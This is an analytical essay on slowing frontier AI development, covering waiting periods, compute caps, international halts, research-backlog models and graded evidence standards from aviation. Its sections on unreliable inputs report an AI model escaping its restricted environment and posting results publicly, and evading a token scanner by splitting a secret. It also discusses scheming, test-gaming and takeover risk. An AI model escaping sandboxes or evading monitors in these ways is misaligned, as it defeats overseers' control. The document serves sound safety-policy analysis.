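Recursive self-improvement goes faster if each new model can start work on its successor as soon as training ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a law to interrupt this loop without a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. A developer that trains a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

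Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference between the two figures as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competition.

A developer could use 14 days to test whether the deception method had worked on the new model, and might catch faults that show up within a week or so. Even 90 days would be too short for checks that need six months of use. The wait also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found, although Amodei would separately let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

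Capability research continues during the wait because the developer can still use its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this model is only slightly behind the new one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. Under these assumptions, both of which he considers generous, the waits would delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He wants to stop the car, and now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure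 for Amodei's proposal.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei would like longer waits, but Häggström reads him as unwilling to adopt them unless competitors do the same. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but waiting periods do more than add delay. Six separate 14-day waits give a developer six chances to find a fault in a model before that model shapes its successor, while a single 84-day delay would give only one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a period longer than 60 to 90 days but considers even 14 days worth something, partly as practice.

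#### The six-week delay

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now moving too. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

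Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks the delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, because research continues during the delay and the company can use whatever it discovers in the postponed run.

A delay before training, however, gives people time to check the methods that will go into a model, whereas a wait after training gives them time to check the resulting model. Bad methods are easier to drop before training.

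### Older models and less computing power

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter limits. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has something better ready.

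One replacement would bar companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. A developer that finished a new model every two months would then be doing its research with a model four or five generations old. Six months of evidence about the deception method would be available three months before the model could be used. The bar would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. But if the bar also covered alignment research, the developer would lose its best agents' help with that too.

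The other replacement would divide up each company's computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for developing more capable models. Auditors would check these percentages. Because better algorithms would let companies do more with the same 5%, the government would also measure capabilities and adjust the minimums.

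These rules have the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. But this also means they do not reward good validation, and a developer with excellent evidence gets the same 5% as one with none. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and keep that risk below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company with a strong safety case could then move faster. But the estimates would be subjective, and the example limit is not very strict, since it allows a risk of 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% over a year.

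### Plan A and Plan S

National rules leave developers in other countries free to continue, so the longest slowdowns depend on international agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In their post announcing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and they stress that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction.

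Under Plan A all AI research is public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They may study new algorithms, but an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Capability therefore rises mainly because companies train larger models on more chips. A very large model can be highly capable while still reasoning in words that people can read. Reviewers would find it much easier to check than a model with a more efficient algorithm, which might reason in numbers that nobody can follow.

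A capability plateau is a period in which AI capability stays roughly constant while people check safety work. In one scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stays near there until researchers are very confident that they can align something smarter. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy during the plateau that doubles roughly every year and in which only 8% of Americans have paid work.

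Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete version. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Two well-known open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as many operations to train as the upper limit allows.

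The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the halt, but they suggest that alignment researchers should first have solved problems for years and reached a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.

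Which plan is better depends largely on how long an agreement would last. If it collapsed after three years, researchers would have had three years of help from improving AI under Plan A, but only roughly the models they started with under Plan S. If the agreement lasts, Plan S looks better, because Plan A requires regulators to keep judging how much more capability is safe, and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

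### Where to stop

The two plans stop at different levels of capability. The argument for stopping later is clearest in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a rough supplement to *AI 2040*. It concerns a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and willing to use most of that lead to pause.

The roadmap would start the pause when AI is just capable enough to take over safety research, provided someone can also make it trustworthy. If the company pauses earlier, its agents are less capable and do less safety research each month. The models it studies are also less like the dangerous ones.

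Beyond that level, smarter agents would add danger but probably little usable research, because people would have to understand the results before letting the agents go further. Doubling the agents' output from 150 results a month to 300 would not help if people can validate only ten. Under the roadmap, the company would keep scaling only if it had very reliable methods against scheming, or if research were limited by intelligence rather than by human understanding.

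This plan works only if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous to control, which may not happen. If control would fail first, the company could stop increasing capability sooner and accept weaker help. The roadmap still suggests that a company with so short a lead should probably accept some risk of losing control, to leave more time for making the AI trustworthy. It concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of a plan with so little time and money. The argument is about how best to use a few months and doesn't show that a few months are enough.

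Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research. They doubt that the first systems able to do this could solve alignment quickly, or that anyone could be justifiably confident of controlling them. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Governments that wait might also lose the ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* examines how this could happen, for example if the hardware spreads too widely or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model.

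Developers may already have passed the point where Scher and colleagues wanted to stop. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a halt agreed now might also have to restrict the use of existing models, which their draft tried to avoid. Yet today's agents are not clearly good enough for the roadmap's plan. They can invent methods to counter failures for which good tests exist, but they did badly on the two open-ended projects that expert reviewers examined.

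### What people could check during a plateau

A plateau is much more useful if the developer first decides which results the next model's safety case needs, because a plateau would not clear the whole backlog of unchecked research. A team that can validate ten results a month would check 60 in six months, while its agents produced another 900. If the safety case relies on only 40 findings, the team can check those in four months.

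Replication is the most straightforward use of the time. Another company could try the deception method on a different family of models, for example.

A slowdown also leaves more time for long-running tests, though this matters more for some faults than for others. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once in 60 days of an agent's work. The chance that one agent shows it is about 21% within 14 days (1 − e^(−14/60)) and about 78% within 90 days. A developer could instead run 100 agents for 14 days and expect to see the fault about 23 times. But if the fault appears only after an agent has spent a month on the same project, even a thousand agents will not show it in 14 days.

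Repairing such faults takes even longer. If each trial of a possible fix lasts three days, an agent that learns from each trial before starting the next can complete four trials in a 14-day wait and 30 in a 90-day wait.

Waiting periods work well for testing predictions about the next model, because the new model is not yet helping to build another. During a delay to pretraining, researchers can write predictions down but not test them. Plan A's gradual scaling would let them score predictions at every small step, but Plan S would let them do this only for models below the limit.

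Holding AI capability at a fixed level cannot reveal behaviour that appears only at higher capability. A model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use might behave well for ten years, but people still would not know how a model that could tell the difference would behave. Researchers can deliberately train a weaker model to misbehave and study it, but they then have to judge how closely it resembles a more capable model that misbehaves without being trained to. More time helps people debate such questions, but they might still disagree.

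### Leaks from safety work into capability

Critics of these designs point out that safety research can make AI more capable. Weak-to-strong supervision is an example, because a method that gets better performance out of a strong model is useful even to developers who don't care about safety. A company could label such work safety research and continue it during a waiting period or under a cap.

Lifland and colleagues respond that auditors need not decide which research is really about safety, because the company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. The company would then gain no private advantage from capability work done there, and outsiders could spot flagrant cheating. This should discourage companies from cheating, but any published work that improves capability would still be available to everyone, including developers in countries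 with no limits.

### An abrupt restart

Algorithms and chips can keep improving during a pause, so capability can jump when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, six weeks of progress would make training about 14% more efficient, which is a small change, but five years would make it 3⁵ = 243 times more efficient. A single invention can also bring a large gain without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

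This is why Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research as well as large training runs. Carlsmith warns that a ban on research is much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because research is difficult to monitor.

Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the agreement failed. Total computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster). A defector could also start using all the prohibited algorithms at once.

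Plan A would put each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them. Forethought doubts that the rival would do so. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would then lose its own, along with factories and robots that make up most of the economy.

Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. This could produce models whose reasoning is harder to read, and algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. But freezing the chip supply is easier to reverse than expanding it. If algorithms turn out to be the greater danger, governments can allow more chips, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had already built.

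### Rivals and investors

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint American and Chinese halt would probably last only a couple of years without wider enforcement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

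Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. Better security at American companies would weaken the effect, though it would also leave rivals further behind.

Another objection is that a pause would waste humanity's best chance to build superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI now advances mainly because investment keeps growing. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom and be difficult to reverse. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction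 now.

The argument holds only if a pause becomes permanent, or nearly so. If investment returned after ten years, the benefits would be delayed by ten years, a large loss but one much easier to weigh against a risk of extinction. The argument also applies mostly to full halts, since a company that must spend 70% of its computing power on customers still has something to sell. Investors did not panic when Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading proves little.

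The fear that a pause would drive away investment also conflicts with the fear that AI progress would restart abruptly afterward. If investors stop funding AI, the supply of chips will not grow a hundredfold during the pause, although cheap research on algorithms might continue.

### Deciding when to resume

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder, especially between countries. An international body that evaluates each step might need to see algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret, and it could concentrate a lot of power. Countries could agree to halt first and work out how to approve further steps later, but if the halt does not hold for long, they will need an approval process quickly.

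There is no agreed test for when to proceed. Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's premise that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, so evidence that satisfied Amodei might not satisfy him.

Developers could at least write part of the test before a plateau begins. For the deception method, they might require two independent replications, six months of operation without a specified failure, and a set number of correct predictions about the next model. This would make it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results, as NASA did when its turbine blades cracked. People would still have to judge how the next model might differ from the models they had tested.

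A halt may also end for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might come to fear a secret project more than the dangers of resuming. Those leaders could then abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves before the checking is finished.

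## How much checking time a slowdown would buy

Whether reviewers could finish their work before a halt ends depends on how long the work would take and how much time each kind of slowdown would provide. A small model of a backlog helps estimate the first, and simulations of AI progress help estimate the second.

### A backlog with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's agents produce 100 alignment results a month, and their output doubles every four months. People and trusted checks can validate 80 a month, and this capacity doubles every 12 months. After *t* months:

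output = 100 × 2^(*t*/4) results a month

capacity = 80 × 2^(*t*/12) results a month

Checking starts only slightly behind, but after a year the agents produce 800 results a month and reviewers can check 160, or 20% of them. By then the agents have produced about 4,040 results in total and reviewers have checked about 1,385. Clearing the backlog of about 2,650 results at 160 a month would take nearly 17 months, even if no new ones arrived.

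Suppose the agents stop for 75 days. Reviewers check 400 results in that time, about 15% of the backlog. When the agents start again at 800 a month, they replace those 400 in less than three weeks. Slowing the growth of output would have helped much more. If output had doubled every 12 months from the start, the backlog after a year would be about 350.

AI reviewers could multiply the developer's checking capacity. If they multiply it by *k*, output overtakes capacity after 6 × log₂(0.8*k*) months. Checking keeps up for 12 months with five times the capacity and for 18 months with ten times. Each further doubling of capacity adds six months.

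But AI reviewers miss errors. Suppose one result in ten has a serious flaw, people catch 90% of the flaws, and AI reviewers catch 70%, about the share the best systems caught in the experiments with planted errors. Suppose also that neither rejects any sound results. With five times the capacity, the AI reviewers check all 4,040 results and let about 120 flawed ones pass. The people check only 1,385 and let about 14 flawed ones pass. If a safety case cites 40 results picked at random from those that passed, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 73% with the AI reviewers and 36% with the people.

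Some checks take a fixed time no matter how many reviewers there are. If reviewers were unlimited but every result needed six months of use before it could be validated, nobody could have validated the roughly 2,980 results from the second half of the year, which is more than the original backlog. A 75-day halt would bring about 885 of them to the six-month mark, and clearing them all would take a six-month halt.

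If the developer limited its reliance instead, it would only have to check the results that its next safety case cites. Checking forty of these would take reviewers about eight days, not counting any checks that need months of use.

### The simulated delays

The AI Futures Project has simulated how far several measures would delay two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives the estimates for waiting periods and for the delay to pretraining. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a cap on the computing power used for capability research.

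| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
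| Cap of 15% of computing power | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60 to 90 days figure, he assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he considers a generous assumption. For the 14 days figure, he assumed that Anthropic keeps to its wait throughout takeoff. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

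Gould and Bostock ran the same model as Lifland and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results fit Lifland's but are not independent evidence, since any fault in the model would affect both. The results also suggest that Häggström's estimate of 84 days for Anthropic's wait is generous, as he said it was.

### How the model works

The simulations use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. The model's core is a feedback loop. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. More capable systems do more of the research and choose better experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Their research improves the software, which makes the next system more capable.

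Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends mostly on how quickly good ideas run out. A stripped-down version shows why:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45) ÷ *S*^β

Here *S* is the efficiency already reached, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 come from a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Suppose AI agents do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and research labour rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(0.55 − β). If β is 0.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes progress about 1.8 times faster, and the loop keeps accelerating. If β is 0.8, the same gain slows progress to 56% of its previous speed.

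A waiting period reduces the labour term in this formula, because agents from an older model do the research. If agents become twice as useful every year, a model that is 60 days old is 11% less useful than the newest one, and research slows by about 6%. If they become twice as useful every month, the older model is a quarter as useful as the newest, and research slows by more than half. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while progress is slow, and much more during a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues see a political advantage in this, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little effect on research.

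A cap on computing power works immediately. In a hypothetical example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. Cutting that share to 15% would slow software progress to about half its former speed if the company lost only experiments, and to about a quarter if it also had to shut down agents in the same proportion. The effect would shrink as the company bought more chips, because 15% of a larger total is more computing power.

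### How far to trust the estimates

The model's forecasts have shifted a lot in both directions. When the AI Futures Project released it in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the group's previous model. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

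In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no strong conclusion. In the meantime, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. If February is right, a rule that starts in January would be in force for only about a month before the first milestone, so it could not delay it much.

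Tadepalli disputes how METR divided up the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If computing power is driving more of the progress, a cap would provide more checking time than the model's estimate, and a waiting period would provide less.

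#### Other models of takeoff

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. Training efficiency has recently risen about tenfold a year, counting both hardware and software, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. To estimate how quickly it would happen, Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

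If all of this progress happened in one year, a 75-day wait would cover as much progress as 1.2 to 3.3 years do now. A test that needed six months of use would span three to eight years' worth of progress. Even after a long wait, reviewers would then have evidence about obsolete models, unless the wait also stopped older models from continuing the research.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* presents an older, less alarming model of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. It gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and a 20% chance of more than ten, though its author warns that these numbers are not robust. In a ten-year takeoff, developers could run six-month checks on most models without any special rule.

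There are also arguments that progress will be slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cut the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Its predicted date is most sensitive to how fast returns to software research diminish and how fast automation spreads. METR published this in February, nine months before it estimated how much Anthropic had sped up, so the date now looks late. The finding about which assumptions matter is still useful.

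*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which developing new algorithms requires computing power for experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A milestone a year away would then be two years away, a far longer delay than any waiting period provides. But this model assumes that software cannot improve explosively without more chips, and the disagreement about takeoff is largely about whether it can.

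Other evidence suggests that caps might do less than this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train two leading models. He concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such innovation much. However, he considered caps on individual projects, whereas Larsen and Dean would limit a company's total. A company with 15% of its chips left for capability research could still run small experiments, but fewer of them.

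### The delays beside the checking

Agents would keep producing results during a four-month delay, so reviewers would not have four months to clear a fixed backlog. In the invented example, monthly output grew from 100 results to 800 over a year. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level of capability at the end of that year, but a slowdown spreads the same growth evenly over a longer period, while checking capacity still doubles every 12 months.

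| Delay to the dangerous level | New results that reviewers can check by then | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17 months |
| 4 months | 25% | 16 months |
| 1 year | 40% | 12 months |
| 2 years | 80% | 4 months |

A 60 to 90 day waiting period would create a delay of about four months, which makes almost no difference to the backlog. The 15% cap would create an estimated delay of a year, which helps considerably but still leaves a year of checking. Checking capacity grows faster than output only if the delay is more than two years.

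The figures in the table also depend on capacity growing over time regardless of AI progress, as it would if the developer steadily hired and trained reviewers or outside institutions gradually built better tests. If capacity grew only because AI reviewers improved, a slowdown in AI would slow that growth too. A one-year delay would then leave the share at 20% and increase the backlog to 33 months of work, because agents would have spent twice as long producing results that nobody could check. A developer therefore has to spend some of the time it gains on kinds of checking that do not depend on better AI.

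For testing a particular model, the length of the wait before it is used matters more than the total delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes at least ten days of testing, possibly rising to 90, before a company uses a new model internally. It argues for a longer period as models improve, because short tests are worse at revealing problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had several of these features. A six-month check would take about twice as long as even the 90-day period.

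A compute cap guarantees no testing time, because the company could use each new model for research the day its training ended, although new models would arrive less often. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows progress at once, with a lag, which keeps recent models out of AI research and has more effect later. They think a cap alone is about as good as a lag alone or slightly better, but the difference is small enough that they would push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

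### How much is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his later proposals would not add that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait provides about a third of a year. The government agency in Amodei's proposal could reach his target by lengthening the wait, but only if it did so early enough.

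The AI Futures Project disagrees with the target. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their own cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S. Lifland does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI agents speeding up the work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, rather than for a fixed period.

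Part of this disagreement is about which problems the extra time would be used to solve. A year is long enough to run the deception method in a real product for six months, repair it and run it for another six. If the main danger comes from faults that tests can expose in current models, a year or two could remove much of the risk. That time would help less with behaviour that appears only in more capable models, and nobody can tell from the backlog how long that problem would take to solve.

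Lifland and colleagues argue that extra time is worth more late in a takeoff, because the danger is greater and the AI systems available to help are smarter. A cap at a fixed percentage gains most of its time early, at lower capability levels. In their example, a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half, from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover. With good regulation based on safety cases, the chance might fall to about 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, but even in this example a well-run slowdown leaves a very large risk.

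Lifland thinks the United States' lead over China is far too short to allow the many years of slowdown he wants. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the lead in months of research understates it. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI takes over more of the research, computing power can increasingly replace researchers. American companies might therefore be able to lose some of their lead now and regain it later, but they would have to speed up again to regain it, probably when checking is hardest.

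## Matching the required evidence to the stakes of a decision

Even a long slowdown would leave developers with more AI-generated findings than they could validate, so they have to decide which ones to check first and how thoroughly. This depends largely on how they plan to use a finding, since a false one does far less harm as the idea for an experiment than as a reason to switch off monitoring. Under graded reliance, developers can use unvalidated findings to guide reversible decisions that take few resources, but never to justify irreversible ones. They require more evidence as the possible harm grows.

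### A rule for when to wait

Suppose a developer can either act on a finding now or validate it first. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the finding is wrong;
- *r*, the chance that validation would reveal the error if there is one;
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong finding;
- *D*, the cost of waiting for validation.

A developer that acts now has an expected loss of *pL*. A developer that waits pays *D* for certain. It also still loses *L* if the finding is wrong and validation misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *r*). Acting now is therefore better when

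*pL* < *D* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* < *D*.

The left side of the simplified version is the loss that validation would prevent on average. The derivation assumes that validation never rejects a sound finding and that dropping a false one causes no loss beyond the delay.

Suppose validation always works (*r* = 1) and waiting costs $2 million. If a wrong finding would spoil a training run worth $20 million, the developer can act now as long as *p* is below 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If a wrong finding would lead to $20 billion of damage, *p* has to be below 2 ÷ 20,000, or 0.01%. A finding that is 95% likely to be true has a *p* of 5%, which is low enough for the first decision but 500 times the limit for the second.

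A developer can also satisfy the rule by making *L* smaller, for example by keeping the old version of a model so that it can switch back. But some steps are harder to reverse than they look. During a test, the long-running model that OpenAI tried out internally in 2026 spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission. The leak did no harm, but it was irreversible because other people had already seen the idea, and a series of later record-breaking entries built on it.

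### Unreliable inputs

The most obvious way to estimate *p* is to replicate a random sample of the agents' findings. If five out of 50 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which is too wide to settle even the $20 million decision. To show that *p* is below 0.01%, the developer would have to replicate about 30,000 findings without a failure. A team that replicates ten a month would need 250 years, and would have to start again whenever it adopted a new model.

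A random sample also makes the findings that a developer most wants to use look more reliable than they are. Those findings are usually the best of hundreds of attempts, so they are more likely than average to have scored well through luck or gaming. A model's good work on other tasks is also a poor guide to the quality of its alignment research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

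A low *r* causes a different problem. Suppose *p* is 1% and *L* is $20 billion, but the only available test would catch just 0.5% of errors. Then *p* × *r* × *L* is $1 million, less than the $2 million cost of waiting, so under the rule the developer should act now. Such a poor test isn't worth waiting for, but acting still has an expected loss of $200 million. The rule doesn't account for this loss because it only compares acting now with acting later.

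The developer therefore also has to decide whether to act at all. If cutting back the monitoring would save $50 million, the developer should keep it. A better test that caught half of all errors would be worth waiting for, but the expected loss from acting on a finding that passed it would still be about $100 million.

In practice *r* can be close to zero without anyone knowing. OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed several kinds of misbehaviour by the long-running model. In one case, a scanner detected an access token (a kind of password) and blocked the model, which then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI then added safeguards that monitor the whole sequence of actions, and replayed a small set of earlier tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,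 and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This result is useful, but replaying known failures can't measure how many unknown ones the safeguards would catch.

Several checks together can reduce *p* much further than one. If *p* starts at 10%, three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would reduce it to about 0.011%, which is almost low enough for the $20 billion decision. But if just 1% of errors would get past all three checks, *p* falls only to about 0.12%. Blind spots that AI reviewers share therefore matter most in the highest-stakes decisions, which require a very low *p*.

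### Graded standards in other industries

Engineers and drug regulators have for decades used rules that require more evidence when more is at stake. DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. A safety assessment assigns the software one of five levels based on how much damage its failure could do, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. At higher levels the developer has to meet more objectives, and someone other than the author has to check some of them.

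| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become more thorough. Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers only if the wheels are spinning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At Level B, two tests could be enough, one in which the reversers open and one in which they stay shut. At Level A, the developer has to show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least three tests.

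Aviation regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could confirm this by testing, since it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Regulators instead ask for evidence of careful work. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes the guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows they have been met.

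There is little evidence that the grading itself helps. Airliners very rarely crash because their code departed from its specification, but aviation has many other safeguards that could explain this. Analysts who examined the software of the C-130J military transport for the UK Ministry of Defence found no significant difference in error rates between Level A and Level B code. The scheme also depends on choosing the right level. The *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing rated a failure of the 737 MAX's MCAS software one step below catastrophic.

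IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, uses the risk to set how reliable a safety system must be. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. It therefore falls in the third of four safety integrity levels, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Higher levels also require the assessor to be more independent. Another person is enough at the lowest level, but the highest requires another organisation.

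Before the standard existed, the UK's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed 44% of them mainly to a poor specification, meaning that people had asked for the wrong thing. Alignment research has a similar weakness when agents optimise a test that does not measure honesty.

#### Drugs approved before the final trial

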